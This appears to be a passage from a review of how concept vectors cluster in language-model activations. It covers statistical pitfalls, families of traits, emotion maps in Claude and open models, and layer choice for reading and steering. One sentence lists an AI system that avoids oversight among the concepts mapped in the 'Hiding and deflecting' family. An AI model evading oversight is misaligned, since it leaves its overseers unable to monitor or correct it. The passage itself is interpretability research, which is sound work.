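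Raw activations have a similar problem, called anisotropy: even randomly chosen tokens have activations with a high average cosine. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) reports that typical cosines in transformers are far higher than those between random vectors of the same length. The near-zero cosine expected of random vectors is therefore too low a baseline for activations. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced much of the effect to between one and five numbers in each activation. In one late layer of XLNet, a 2019 model, a single number out of 768 contributed more than 99% of the average cosine between random tokens. In a late layer of BERT, another older model, removing one number left cosines that explained less than 5% of the variation in the original ones. The numbers that dominated cosine similarity were not the ones that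 most affected the models' predictions.

A number that varies widely between texts can still dominate the cosines after one pole is subtracted from the other. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardisation, which subtracts each number's average and divides by its standard deviation. After this step, the cosines matched human judgements of word similarity more closely.

Centring also makes the vectors add up to zero, so they cannot all point in similar directions. If n centred vectors have equal lengths, the average cosine between them is exactly −1/(n − 1). For example, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are at right angles, but after centring the cosine between each pair is −0.5. The average is −0.11 for ten vectors and only −0.006 for 171. In *The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses*, Garrido, Vaziri-Pashkam and colleagues (2013) simulated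 brain responses to faces and houses with a correlation of 0.3. Subtracting the average changed the correlation to −1, as it always does with two conditions.

Garrido and colleagues advise researchers to skip this step unless the shared component is very large, as it was in Gangloff's vectors. A centred cosine compares two concepts relative to the rest of the list, so a negative value doesn't show that the model treats them as opposites. For vectors between named opposites, such as honesty and deception, swapping the two poles reverses the vector, so the average of the set also depends on which pole the researcher listed first.

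### What two-dimensional pictures add and remove

Papers often show clusters as islands on a map made with t-SNE, an algorithm that places points on a page so that near neighbours stay near. It first turns the distances from each point into neighbour probabilities:

p(j given i) = exp(−d²ᵢⱼ / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d²ᵢₖ / 2σᵢ²)

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between points i and j, and the sum runs over all points except i. The algorithm adjusts σᵢ so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours, called the perplexity, which the researcher chooses. It then calculates corresponding probabilities from the points' positions on the page and moves the points until the two sets of probabilities match as well as possible.

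Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, show that the islands can look the same however weak the clusters are. Adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies both the numerator and denominator by exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), so the probabilities stay the same. Suppose points in the same group are 1 apart and points in different groups are 3 apart, which gives a silhouette of 0.67. Adding 1,000 to every squared distance changes these distances to 31.64 and 31.76 and lowers the silhouette to 0.004, but t-SNE can still produce exactly the same picture. In high-dimensional data, all points are often almost equally far apart, as in this second case.

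t-SNE can also break up continuous data. In *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024) moved a new point steadily from the centre of one cloud of data to the centre of an overlapping one. The point's best position in the plot can jump suddenly from one side to the other, which opens a gap where the data have none. A low perplexity also tends to split the plot into many small fragments. UMAP, which Sofroniew and colleagues used for their map of emotions, belongs to the same family and has similar problems. *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization* (2026) also notes that t-SNE can generate clusters that are not in the data.

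Scherbakov and colleagues mapped concepts with t-SNE, which can show separate islands even where the original activations have no clear gaps. In those activations, the nearest neighbours of warmth versus coldness have cosines of 0.943, 0.887 and 0.850, and the values keep falling without a gap that would mark the edge of a cluster. The map's colours are better evidence of groups than the white space between islands, because they come from running the Leiden algorithm on the original cosines. However, Leiden can also divide a continuum into groups.

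A plot of the first two principal components keeps nearby points close together, but separate groups can overlap in it because it is a flat projection. In Sofroniew and colleagues' study, the first two components accounted for 26% and 15% of the variance among emotion vectors, so a plot leaves out 59%. Scherbakov and colleagues needed 46 directions to account for 90% of the variation among their vectors in Qwen3-8B.

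A plot of the top components may leave out features that are as important to the model's computation as the ones it shows. In one of the networks that Lampinen and colleagues describe, an easy feature accounted for more than half of the variance and a hard one for about 5%, although the network classified both perfectly. The top components showed clear clusters for the easy feature and almost no structure for the hard one.

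### Controls for a clustering claim

A high average cosine within a group means little without a baseline, so Scherbakov and colleagues compared their communities with random groups of the same size from the same set. The 15 communities they named had average cosines between 0.38 and 0.76 in Qwen3-8B, while the random groups averaged about 0.07. A large difference is expected, because the algorithm chose the communities for their similarity. The results in other models are more informative: the same groups, found in Qwen, had average cosines of 0.37 to 0.71 in Llama and 0.35 to 0.74 in Gemma. But neighboring vectors in a continuum would also have a higher average cosine than a random group, so this control shows that the members of a community are close together, not that there is a boundary around them.

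Shuffling labels tests whether clusters match categories defined in advance. Iyer and colleagues sorted the emotions into families, such as joy and fear, and measured how often comments with different emotions fell into the same cluster. This happened 1.7 to 2.2 times as often when the two emotions belonged to the same family as when they belonged to different families. They then reassigned the emotions to families at random 10,000 times, keeping the family sizes fixed. The p-value was 0.0001 in every model, about the lowest that 10,000 shuffles can give.

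The uncertainty of such results depends on the number of concepts, not the number of pairs. A poor estimate of the vector for grief, for example, affects all 170 of its cosines with other emotions. Gangloff therefore calculated his confidence intervals by resampling whole concepts. Resampling pairs would have made the intervals too narrow.

A researcher can check whether noise in the vectors affects the groups by building vectors from separate halves of the texts, clustering each set and comparing the groups. To test whether close neighbours are really different concepts, Scherbakov and colleagues compared each concept's vector from one half with its nearest neighbour's vector from the other, so that shared noise couldn't make them look more alike. In all three models, every concept was at least 2.4 times as far from its nearest neighbour as estimation noise would explain. Even warmth and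 empathy, whose vectors have a cosine of 0.943, are therefore distinguishable.

Finally, the groups should stay much the same under reasonable changes to the number of clusters (k), the number of neighbours, the resolution and the random start. The adjusted Rand index measures how well two groupings agree, with 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance. If honesty and candour are grouped together at k = 10 but not at other values from 5 to 20, their grouping depends on the researcher's choice of k.

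## Which concepts cluster together?

Most of the groups researchers have found are what a person would expect. Honesty lies near owning up to mistakes, fear near panic, and cities near other cities. A few are less obvious, such as one that includes both working computer code and conscientiousness. The two most detailed maps date from 2026. Scherbakov and colleagues mapped 1,036 pairs of opposites in three small open models, while Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic mapped 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's commercial models.

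### Fifteen families of behaviour and character

Scherbakov and colleagues used the Leiden algorithm to find 25 communities with one graph setting and 30 with another, and named 15 of the 25. The table lists each family's size and the average cosine between its members at layer 21 of 36 in Qwen3-8B, layer 18 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 24 of 42 in gemma-2-9b.

| Family | Members | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
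|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation and compromise | 29 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Getting it right | 29 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Honesty and owning up | 42 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Warmth and care | 67 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Admitting you don't know | 36 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Optimism and progress | 42 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Checking carefully | 69 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Rules and hierarchy | 38 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
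| Fairness and openness | 52 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Asking and clarifying | 27 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Control and dominance | 74 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Hiding and deflecting | 45 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Bending the rules | 34 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Caution and safety | 56 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Creativity and imagination | 63 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

Even the loosest family is far tighter than a random group of the same size, which has an average cosine of about 0.07. But members of the same family are not near-duplicates. A cosine of 0.76 corresponds to an angle of about 41 degrees and 0.38 to about 68 degrees, so two typical members of the creativity family are closer to perpendicular than to parallel.

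The researchers built their list of concepts from 148 classes, and several families combine concepts from different classes. The central members of "getting it right" include correct code, a working program and passing tests, along with reliability, organisation and the personality trait of conscientiousness. "Hiding and deflecting" is even more mixed. Its central members include corporate secrecy, denial, dishonour, avoidant coping (dealing with stress by not facing it), fake auditors and an AI system that avoids oversight. These come from stories about companies, private lives and attacks on software, but all involve somebody concealing something or refusing to face it.

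The network contained every vector and its negative, 2,072 points in all, so each member of a family is one pole of a pair. Reversing two vectors leaves the cosine between them unchanged, so if warmth is close to empathy, coldness is equally close to indifference. Some of the ten unnamed communities are therefore probably mirror images of named ones, and there are fewer than 25 independent groupings. The 15 named families contain 703 of the points, about a third.

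None of the families has a clear boundary. Warmth's nearest neighbours include empathy (cosine 0.943), emotional availability (0.887) and care (0.850). Its cosines with other concepts fall gradually from there to a median of 0.163, so a boundary around "warmth and care" could be drawn almost anywhere in that range.

### What the list leaves out

A family can appear only if its members are on the list. Scherbakov and colleagues chose their pairs for AI safety, and 36 of them concern reasoning and the quality of solutions, which probably helps explain why "checking carefully" is one of the largest families. They found no family of animals or places because their list had few or no such concepts.

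In *PaCE*, an earlier study, Luo, Ding and colleagues (2024) mapped ordinary vocabulary instead. They took the 40,000 most frequent words in the Brown Corpus, a standard collection of American English, and had GPT-4 write about 30 short texts for each. They then extracted a direction for every word and plotted the first 10,000 from LLaMA2-13B-Chat, an older Meta model. The directions cluster by everyday topic: education (college, university, academy, institute), countries and states, cities, food and clothing, and positive emotions. The words closest to "love" include "affection" and "friendship".

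Luo and colleagues also report a clear boundary between cities and countries, but they saw it in a UMAP plot, which can show gaps that aren't in the original activations. The individual directions are probably noisy too, because there were only 30 texts per word. The plot is good evidence that words on the same topic lie near one another, but weaker evidence that the topics are separate.

### Six axes that run through all the families

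Two concepts can lie close together for a reason much broader than their topic, for example because both are good things. To find such broad directions, Scherbakov and colleagues scaled all 1,036 vectors to length 1 and looked for the axes that account for most of their combined squared length. The calculation resembles principal component analysis without the step of subtracting the average. An axis's share is the average squared cosine between it and the n concept vectors:

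share = (1/n) Σ cos²(vᵢ, axis)

Squaring removes the sign, so it makes no difference whether the researchers listed honesty or deception first. The leading axis runs from bad to good, which psychologists call valence. Its share in Qwen3-8B is 23.8%, equivalent to every concept having a cosine of about 0.49 with it, in one direction or the other. These are the six largest axes in Llama-3.1-8B, at layer 22:

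| Axis | Share | Pairs that lie far along it |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | 22.8% | Earning or breaking trust; collaboration or sabotage |
| Order and boundaries | 12.6% | Protocols or improvisation; order or chaos |
| Authenticity | 10.0% | Authenticity or inauthenticity; revealing or masking one's preferences |
| Self-expansion | 6.2% | Seeking or avoiding influence; seeking status or being humble about it |
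| Epistemic humility | 5.8% | Admitting uncertainty or feigning certainty; hedging or unwarranted assertion |
| Traditionalism | 3.7% | Conformity or independence; following or breaking customs |

Shared valence can have a large effect on cosines. The vector for earning trust has a cosine of 0.90 with the valence axis, and the vector for collaboration has a cosine of 0.87. Multiplying the two gives 0.78, which is the part of their mutual cosine that comes from valence alone. Their other components can raise or lower this by at most 0.22, so their cosine must be at least 0.56. The two concepts would therefore appear related even if the model represented nothing in common between them except that both are good.

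In Qwen3-8B, the first six axes account for 64% of the concepts' squared length, and about a third of the median concept's squared length lies outside them. Scherbakov and colleagues also calculate an effective number of axes, defined as 1 divided by the sum of the axes' squared shares. The result is 10.3, about what ten equal axes would give, although the actual axes are very unequal. After the sixth, each axis accounts for less than 2.5% of the squared length, and the researchers found neighbouring axes hard to tell apart.

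To check that the first axis is valence, the team computed a sentiment direction by subtracting the average activation on one-star Amazon reviews from the average on five-star reviews. This direction separated the two kinds of review with an AUROC of 0.978, so it captures sentiment in reviews well. The only evidence linking it to the concepts is its cosine with the average of the 1,036 concept vectors, which closely follows the first axis. In the middle layers, that cosine was about 0.3, far above chance for activations of this size. The two directions still differ considerably, since liking a product is not the same as approving of someone's conduct.

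The size of the valence axis also depends partly on which pairs are on the list. Pairs chosen for AI safety mostly set a desirable behaviour against an undesirable one. A list of pairs such as loud and quiet, or coastal and inland, would presumably give valence a smaller share.

All six axes recur in the other two models. Scherbakov and colleagues found that the positions of the 1,036 concepts along each axis in Qwen correlate at 0.93 to 0.99 with their positions along the matching axis in Gemma or Llama. Each concept's list of neighbours is also similar across models, with a median rank correlation of 0.987, and only a tenth of concepts fall below 0.967. Agreement is highest for ways of treating people, such as active listening and setting boundaries (above 0.994), and among the lowest for procedures such as working backward from a goal (0.896).

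The researchers conclude that one of these models can stand in for the others on broad questions about neighbourhoods and clusters. That is reasonable for these three, which are similar in size, though the few strong axes they share may account for most of the agreement.

### The emotions of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the stories they used to map its emotion concepts. For each of 171 emotions, it wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour wanting to install a fence or a traveller missing an important event because of a delayed flight. They told the model not to name the emotion or use direct synonyms, so it had to convey nervousness through details like sweaty palms or drumming fingers. The researchers ran all 205,200 stories through the model and averaged the activations for each emotion, starting from the 50th token of each story.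 They then subtracted the average over all emotions, which also removed much of what the topics contributed because every emotion had the same 100 topics.

Finally, they collected activations on dialogues without emotional content, found the directions that explained half of the variation in those activations, and removed these directions from the emotion vectors. The main results also held without this step. The map comes from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, at the late end of the middle layers.

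K-means with ten clusters gave the following groups, which Claude itself named:

| Cluster | Size | Some of its members |
|---|---|---|
| Fear and overwhelm | 41 | afraid, panicked, worried, disgusted, amazed |
| Despair and shame | 32 | heartbroken, guilty, lonely, nostalgic, infatuated |
| Hostile anger | 25 | furious, irritated, scornful, stubborn |
| Exuberant joy | 20 | happy, ecstatic, eager, optimistic |
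| Compassionate gratitude | 15 | kind, thankful, hopeful, relieved |
| Depleted disengagement | 15 | bored, tired, depressed, indifferent |
| Peaceful contentment | 9 | calm, serene, safe, patient |
| Competitive pride | 9 | proud, smug, greedy, vengeful |
| Vigilant suspicion | 3 | paranoid, suspicious, vigilant |
| Playful amusement | 2 | amused, playful |

The centres of these clusters are easy to recognise, and most of the odd cases are at the margins. Amazed and awestruck are in the same cluster as horrified, perhaps because all three involve being taken aback. Proud clusters with vindictive and spiteful rather than with happy. Optimistic and hopeful mean nearly the same thing, but optimistic is in the joy cluster and hopeful is in the gratitude cluster. Neither disgust nor surprise has its own cluster.

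The first principal component explains 26% of the variance and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second explains 15% and runs from serene and reflective states to angry and playful ones. Sofroniew and colleagues compared both components with ratings from a human study of 45 of the same emotions. Positions on the first component correlated with how pleasant people rated each emotion (r = 0.81), and positions on the second with how arousing they rated it (r = 0.66). The second correlation is imprecise. If the 45 emotions were a random sample, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.45 to 0.80. In some layers, arousal lies along a mixture of the second and third components.

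The team also found this arrangement elsewhere in the model's activations. They generated dialogues in which a human and an AI assistant felt different emotions, and made one set of vectors for the speaker's emotion and another for the other party's. The two vectors for the same emotion were almost at right angles, but the cosines between emotions within one set closely resembled those within the other, so fear was close to panic in both. Replacing the human and the assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2" made little difference. The model therefore seems to represent the relations between emotions in much the same way for speakers and listeners, but along separate directions.

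Sofroniew and colleagues present the map as a sanity check. They expected that a simple embedding model, which turns texts into vectors, would show a similar structure when applied to the stories, or perhaps even to the emotion words alone.

### The same emotions in open models

Claude's activations are not public, so other researchers can test the map only by repeating the work on open models. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, did so with a version of Google's Gemma 2 27B that had not been trained as an assistant. He kept the 171 words, the prompts and every setting that the original study disclosed, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new stories. He read 300 of them and judged that 298 clearly showed the intended emotion.

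The first two components carried 26.7% and 13.4% of the variance, close to the original figures. The correlation with human ratings was 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal. The valence correlation held whether Hollowell used all 171 emotions or a smaller list, and across a wide range of layers. The arousal correlation reached 0.67 only in late layers with the full list, so he does not count it as replicated.

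K-means again produced recognisable families, but their membership depended on the random starting centres. About a third of the emotions changed cluster between runs, and the average adjusted Rand index was 0.686. Hollowell also found similar neighbours and families in the lists of numbers that Gemma looks up for each token before any layer processes them, which confirmed part of what the original team had expected about simpler representations. The correlation between these lists and human valence ratings was 0.48.

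He then tested the map on text not written for the purpose. Emotions with similar vectors tended to score highly on the same tokens, and the cosines between vectors correlated with this overlap at 0.907. Some of the agreement is automatic, since two vectors that point nearly the same way will give similar scores to almost any text.

Claude wrote the stories in both the original study and this replication, so the shared structure could partly reflect how Claude writes about emotion. *Gemotions*, another replication, published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, instead used 171,000 stories written by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite to study a compressed version of Gemma4-31B. Valence was again the first component, explaining 32 to 39% of the variance at each of the 11 layers tested. Synonyms had nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.974 between afraid and scared and 0.966 between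 grateful and thankful.

The second component in *Gemotions* ran from stubborn, vindictive and spiteful at one end to serene, peaceful and nostalgic at the other. *Gemotions* describes this as a difference in disposition rather than arousal. It looks much like the second component in Claude, which also separated anger from serenity, so the two studies may have found a similar axis and named it differently. The strongest opposites were disturbed and smug (−0.797) and disturbed and self-confident (−0.793), rather than textbook pairs like happy and sad.

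The clusters differed more between the two studies than the first axis did. At layer 40 of 60, *Gemotions* cut a hierarchical tree into 15 groups. Words for surprise and confusion, which were in the fear cluster in Claude, formed their own group of 11. "Disgusted" moved from fear to anger, and "proud" moved from the vengeful emotions to the joyful ones. The studies used different models, stories, algorithms and numbers of clusters, so the results don't show which difference moved which word.

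### Separate categories or a continuous space?

These maps can be read in two ways. A model might represent concepts such as fear and anger as separate categories with gaps between them, or it might place them in a continuous space with a few strong axes, where "fear" is a name for a region. Psychologists have long asked this question about emotions, and *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) examines it in language models, comparing discrete categories with the dimensions of valence and arousal.

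The gradual fall in cosines around warmth supports the continuous reading, as does the way the number of groups changes with the settings, as with the 25 and 30 communities. Hollowell's unstable clusters are weaker evidence for it. If there were seven well-separated emotions, k-means would have to split some of them arbitrarily to produce ten clusters, and different runs could split them differently. Instability at one value of k is therefore compatible with real categories, though instability at every value would be harder to reconcile with them.

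High cosines within a family are weak evidence for categories, because the choice of words alone can create dense patches. A clustering algorithm given the temperatures 10, 11, 12, 30, 31 and 32 degrees will find two groups, although temperature is continuous and the gap is only in the list. The emotion list contains "afraid", "frightened", "scared", "terrified" and "panicked", and the list of Scherbakov and colleagues contains "correct code", "code without errors" and "a working program". Each set would form a tight group in any space that reflected meaning. A better test would be to add intermediate concepts, such as mixtures of fear and anger, and see whether their vectors fall between the clusters or inside one of them.

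However, an account based only on valence and arousal would leave out much of what distinguishes the families. Take two invented vectors whose first two numbers are valence and arousal, with terrified at (−3, 2, 2, 0) and furious at (−3, 2, 0, 2). They are identical on the first two axes, but their cosine across all four numbers is 0.76, and an algorithm could use the last two to separate a group of fear words from a group of anger words. Real emotion vectors also have most of their variance outside the two main components.

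The two readings can both be true. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) uses the psychologist James Russell's distinction between "core affect", a continuous background described by valence and arousal, and the particular emotions, such as anger, that emerge from it. On this view, the axes and the labels explain different things, so a study shouldn't substitute one for the other.

A continuous space with dense regions currently fits the evidence best, and the valence axis is its most dependable feature. Valence was the leading dimension for 171 emotions and for 1,036 mostly ethical and practical contrasts, in models from several companies and with stories by different writers. Hollowell notes a precedent from the 1950s, when Charles Osgood and his collaborators found that evaluation (how good or bad something seems) was a leading dimension in people's judgements of what words mean. Models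 could have learned this dimension from human writing.

The families are less well established, but their core members tend to group together even when the boundaries vary between studies. For example, fear and panic are close together in every one of these emotion maps, but some studies group pride with joy and others group it with vengefulness.

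## Why do researchers look in the middle layers?

The usual explanation for looking in the middle layers is that a model's layers have different roles. Early layers combine tokens into words, middle layers build more abstract content, and late layers prepare the next token. A concept vector from an early layer would then mostly reflect vocabulary, and one from a late layer would mostly reflect the words the model is about to write. Experiments broadly support this account, but they give much less support to the idea that one particular middle layer is special.

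### The usual account

The best-known version comes from *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), for which researchers deleted single layers from language models or swapped neighbouring ones. They proposed that all such models work in four stages:

1. Detokenization: the model combines neighbouring tokens into words and names.
2. Feature engineering: it builds up information about the context. Probes become much more accurate, but the model makes little progress towards the next token.
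3. Prediction ensembling: it favours some candidate tokens and suppresses others.
4. Residual sharpening: it removes information it no longer needs, which would only add noise to the prediction.

Feature engineering is the stage that matters for concept vectors. Researchers also look in the middle layers for representations that different languages share.

Scherbakov and colleagues found a similar progression in Qwen3-8B. They scored 3.3 million story tokens on their concept vectors and checked which words each score depended on. Near layer 1, a token's score correlated at 0.36 with the leaning of the word itself (for example, "lied" leans towards deception), but this fell to 0.075 by the last layer. The correlation with the preceding words levelled off around layer 12 and was 0.44 at layer 22. The correlation with later words rose from about zero to 0.14 at layer 22 and 0.21 at layer 32.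 From layer 7 on, punctuation marks gave clearer scores than nouns or verbs. A comma has no meaning related to honesty, so the information in its score must come from the surrounding text.

### Do the early layers finish the words?

Several studies have found detokenization in the early layers. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which models built a single representation of names such as "Beats Music" in those layers. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) located the process more precisely with activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another to see what changes. In Llama2-7B, English detokenization took place in two steps at layer 1. Across twelve models, the depth depended on how the model encodes word order. Detokenization took one to five layers in models with rotary position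 encoding, now the usual method, and five to ten in models with an older method.

Later layers still use the separate tokens. In *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026) merged the activations of all the tokens in a word or phrase at a chosen layer, then ran the remaining layers. If the model had already combined the tokens into a stable unit of meaning, merging them should do little harm. They tested eight models on naming a word from its definition, giving a synonym and giving a more general term. They tested each model only on items it had already answered correctly.

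On the definition task, averaging the tokens of each word in Llama3-8B lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points near the first layer, 6 points a quarter of the way through, 3 points at three-quarters and 2 points at the end. Keeping only the last token of each word lowered accuracy by 95 points at a quarter of the depth and 60 points at three-quarters. In Gemma-2B, averaging lowered accuracy more at three-quarters (31 points) than at a quarter (16 points). Merging random groups of tokens lowered accuracy more than merging real words, so the losses reflect linguistic structure as well as the disturbance from merging.

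Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that models compose meaning across all their layers instead of in particular ones. The experiment gives stronger evidence that later layers depend on individual tokens than it gives about where meaning forms, because merging tokens later leaves fewer layers for the damage to affect. But it counts against a strict version of the four stages, in which the model combines tokens into words early and then works only with whole words.

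### The change halfway through

An early sign of a boundary in the middle layers came from a 2024 study by Doimo, Serra and colleagues, *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*. They compared two ways to make a model better at a task: few-shot prompting, which puts solved examples in the prompt, and fine-tuning, which trains the model further on such examples. Using 9,181 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, they recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt. They then grouped the prompts with an algorithm that looks for dense regions, so they did not have to choose the number of clusters.

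In Llama3-8b, the arrangement changed abruptly near layer 17 of 32. When the prompt included solved examples, the first half of the model had 60 to 70 clusters, and the later layers had 10 to 20. The early clusters grouped questions by subject. With five examples in the prompt, the adjusted Rand index, which measures agreement between the clusters and the 57 subjects, reached 0.82, and related subjects such as medicine and biology lay close together. After the change, the fine-tuned model had four or five large clusters, most of them dominated by one answer letter. Few-shot prompting produced almost no grouping by letter in the 8-billion-parameter model, but it did produce it in the 70-billion-parameter model.

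The late clusters fit the usual account well, because the next token in this task is the answer letter, but the subject clusters fit it less well, because they were cleanest at layer 3 or 4, far below the middle. One possible reason is that five examples from the same subject contain enough of its vocabulary to make the topic clear within a few layers. Without examples, the clusters matched the subjects much less closely (below 0.27), and the match stayed roughly level until layer 13. The depth at which a topic becomes readable therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model. The sharp boundary may also be partly due to the task, since ordinary text rarely ends in a choice between four letters.

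### How attention and MLPs build a concept vector

The residual stream is a running total, so a concept vector is a running total too. Scherbakov and colleagues used this to split each vector into the contributions of individual parts of the model:

v = Δe + Σ (a_b + m_b)

Each term is a difference between the averages for the two poles. Δe is the difference in the starting lists of numbers, a_b is the difference in what attention adds at layer b, and m_b is the difference in what the multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds there. The sum runs over every layer below the one where the researcher reads the vector.

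They then measured how much each MLP contributes along the direction that the concept vector has at the end of the model:

share = (m_b · v) / ‖v‖²

Suppose the final vector is (4, 0). An MLP that adds (−0.4, 1) has a share of −0.1, so it removes a tenth of the final vector's length. One that adds (0.8, 1) has a share of 0.2. The second coordinate doesn't affect the share because it measures movement perpendicular to the final vector.

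For 259 pairs of concepts, the median share was negative over a long stretch of layers and then turned positive near the middle:

| Model | Layers | MLPs reduce the concept | First layer that rebuilds it | Depth | Best layer for reading | Best layer for steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 9–18 | 19 | 53% | 23 | 19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 5–14 | 15 | 47% | 15 | 14 |
| gemma-2-9b | 42 | 15–22 | 23 | 55% | 24 | 22 |

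The best layers for reading and steering both lie within four layers of the turning point. The best layer for reading is the one where single tokens gave the clearest scores, and the best for steering is the one where another model judged that the text expressed the concept most strongly.

Attention works against the MLPs in the first half of the model. By layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, the total that attention had added to a concept pointed largely opposite to the total that the MLPs had added (a cosine of about −0.7). The MLPs shrank and rebuilt both the concept's direction and the direction for the situation that both stories share, at almost the same layers, so the reduction isn't specific to concepts.

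To test what the MLPs respond to, the team moved their input slightly along about a thousand directions and measured the response. At layer 10, the MLP opposed the movement in nearly every case. Its response was 0.34 times the size of the movement for random directions, 0.19 for concept vectors, and only about 0.08 for the directions along which activations vary most. In the middle layers, concept vectors drew almost exactly the same response as other directions with equal natural variation. Concepts therefore seem to persist through these layers because activations vary strongly along them, and any other strongly varying direction would persist too.

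The turning point is less precise than it looks in the table. All the parts together make up the final vector, so their shares must add up to 1 and some must be positive. The turning point also depends on the reference direction. When the researchers measured each MLP in Qwen3-8B against the concept vector as it stood at that layer, the change came at layer 22, or 61% of the depth. They also tested steering only in roughly the middle third of each model, so they could only have found the best steering layer there. Within that third, steering reached at least 90% of its highest score at layers 16 to 24 in Qwen, 13 to 18 in Llama and 20 to 27 in gemma. Layer 24 was the last one they tested in Qwen.

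The middle layers' advantage for probing also shrinks as texts get longer. In Qwen3-8B, a probe using the first 64 generated tokens reached an AUROC of 0.95 only at layers 18 to 27. With 128 tokens, it reached 0.95 at every layer from 1 to 36.

### A plateau from a quarter of the depth

Gangloff measured how well the vectors for 136 mathematical concepts picked out texts about their own concept, using the activation at each text's last token. Before the first layer, the AUROC was at chance, 0.49 to 0.50. After one layer it was 0.65 to 0.67, and it kept rising for about the first quarter of the model. It then stayed between 0.72 and 0.79 up to the second-to-last layer in all four models he tested, and fell somewhat at the last layer. Averaging over all of each text's tokens raised the plateau to between 0.95 and 0.97. It also raised the score before the first layer to about 0.90, so vocabulary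 accounts for much of that improvement.

Concepts can be read about equally well throughout the plateau, but their vectors keep changing direction from layer to layer. The cosine between a concept's vectors at adjacent layers was 0.88 to 0.90. If the changes at successive layers are unrelated, a cosine of 0.89 per layer implies a cosine of about 0.31 between vectors ten layers apart. Gangloff found the same drift in 20 pseudo-concepts, each built from randomly chosen texts, so the drift is a property of the residual stream and not specific to mathematics.

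The relations between concepts hardly changed. Gangloff's tables of cosines from different layers correlated at 0.98 to 0.99. Vectors can change direction and keep the same relations if they all turn together. For example, the arrows (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.8. A quarter turn makes them (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). Each is now at a right angle to its old position, but the cosine between them is still 0.8. Real vectors behave partly like this. Gangloff fitted one shared rotation to three-quarters of the concepts and used it to predict where the others would point four layers later. The predictions had cosines of 0.79 to 0.91 with the actual vectors, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 if he assumed that the vectors had not moved.

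These figures probably make the relations look a little more stable than they are, because he used the same texts at every layer and any quirks in those texts recur in every table. Even so, a cluster map from layer 12 should look much like one from layer 20, although each layer needs its own concept vectors. The emotion studies are consistent with this, since valence was the leading dimension over a wide range of layers in both replications.

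The plateau does not rule out stages altogether. The cosines between layers fell into three blocks in all four models, with boundaries at about 25% and 70% of the depth. The central block is wider than the middle third, but its position fits the usual account.

### Where do 17 concepts settle?

Henry tried to find the layer where directions stop turning for 17 concepts, including sentiment, deception and urgency. He defined the handoff layer as the first layer after each stretch around a separation peak. Judged by each concept's highest-scoring stretch, most concepts settled in the last 15 to 30% of the model. Specificity, plurality and sentiment settled earliest, on average before 72% of the model's depth. Authorization, temporal order, certainty and threat severity settled latest, at 86% or beyond.

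Part of this pattern comes from the definition of a handoff, which weakens the case for looking later than the middle. The last stretch always ends at the model's final layer, so every concept has one handoff there whatever its direction does. Henry also checked stability over only one step. For stretches that ended before the final layer, the average cosine across that step was 0.83. That is no higher than the usual cosine between adjacent layers in Gangloff's models, so it is weak evidence that a direction has stopped turning.

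Henry's best test removed a concept's direction at chosen layers and measured how well the two sets of texts could still be told apart at the final layer. Removal at the handoff layers did more damage than removal at the peaks in 69% of 493 combinations of concept and model. But handoff layers come later than peaks, so the model has fewer layers left in which to recover. When he compared the handoff layers with the same number of other layers at similar depths, removal at the handoff layers did more damage only 53% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. This corrected comparison is in the August 2026 revision of the paper, which withdrew several claims from the May version. Henry now attributes the advantage to depth and no longer treats the handoff layer as a special place to extract a vector.

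### Why the best layer for reading may not be the best for steering

A researcher can read a concept from any layer where the information is present. Steering the model with that concept also requires later layers to use the vector the researcher adds. A vector added very late can influence little of the model's computation, while one added early must pass through MLPs that shrink it.

Scherbakov and colleagues turned this reasoning into a formula for how strongly a vector added at layer r should affect the text:

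E(r) = Σ m_b⁺ × Π (1 + g)

The sum runs over the layers from r upwards. For each layer b, m_b⁺ is the MLP's share if it is positive and zero otherwise. The product runs over the layers between r and b, and g measures how much each one shrinks or amplifies the concept. All the numbers come from running the model on the stories without steering. The formula's best layer was within one layer of the judged best in all three models, and its predictions for the other layers correlated with the judged scores at 0.91 to 0.96.

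In Gangloff's experiments, too, steering worked over a narrower range of layers than reading. In a 28-layer model, adding concept vectors worked best at layers 8 to 16 and about half as well at layers 4 and 24, although reading worked nearly as well at layer 24 as at any other layer.

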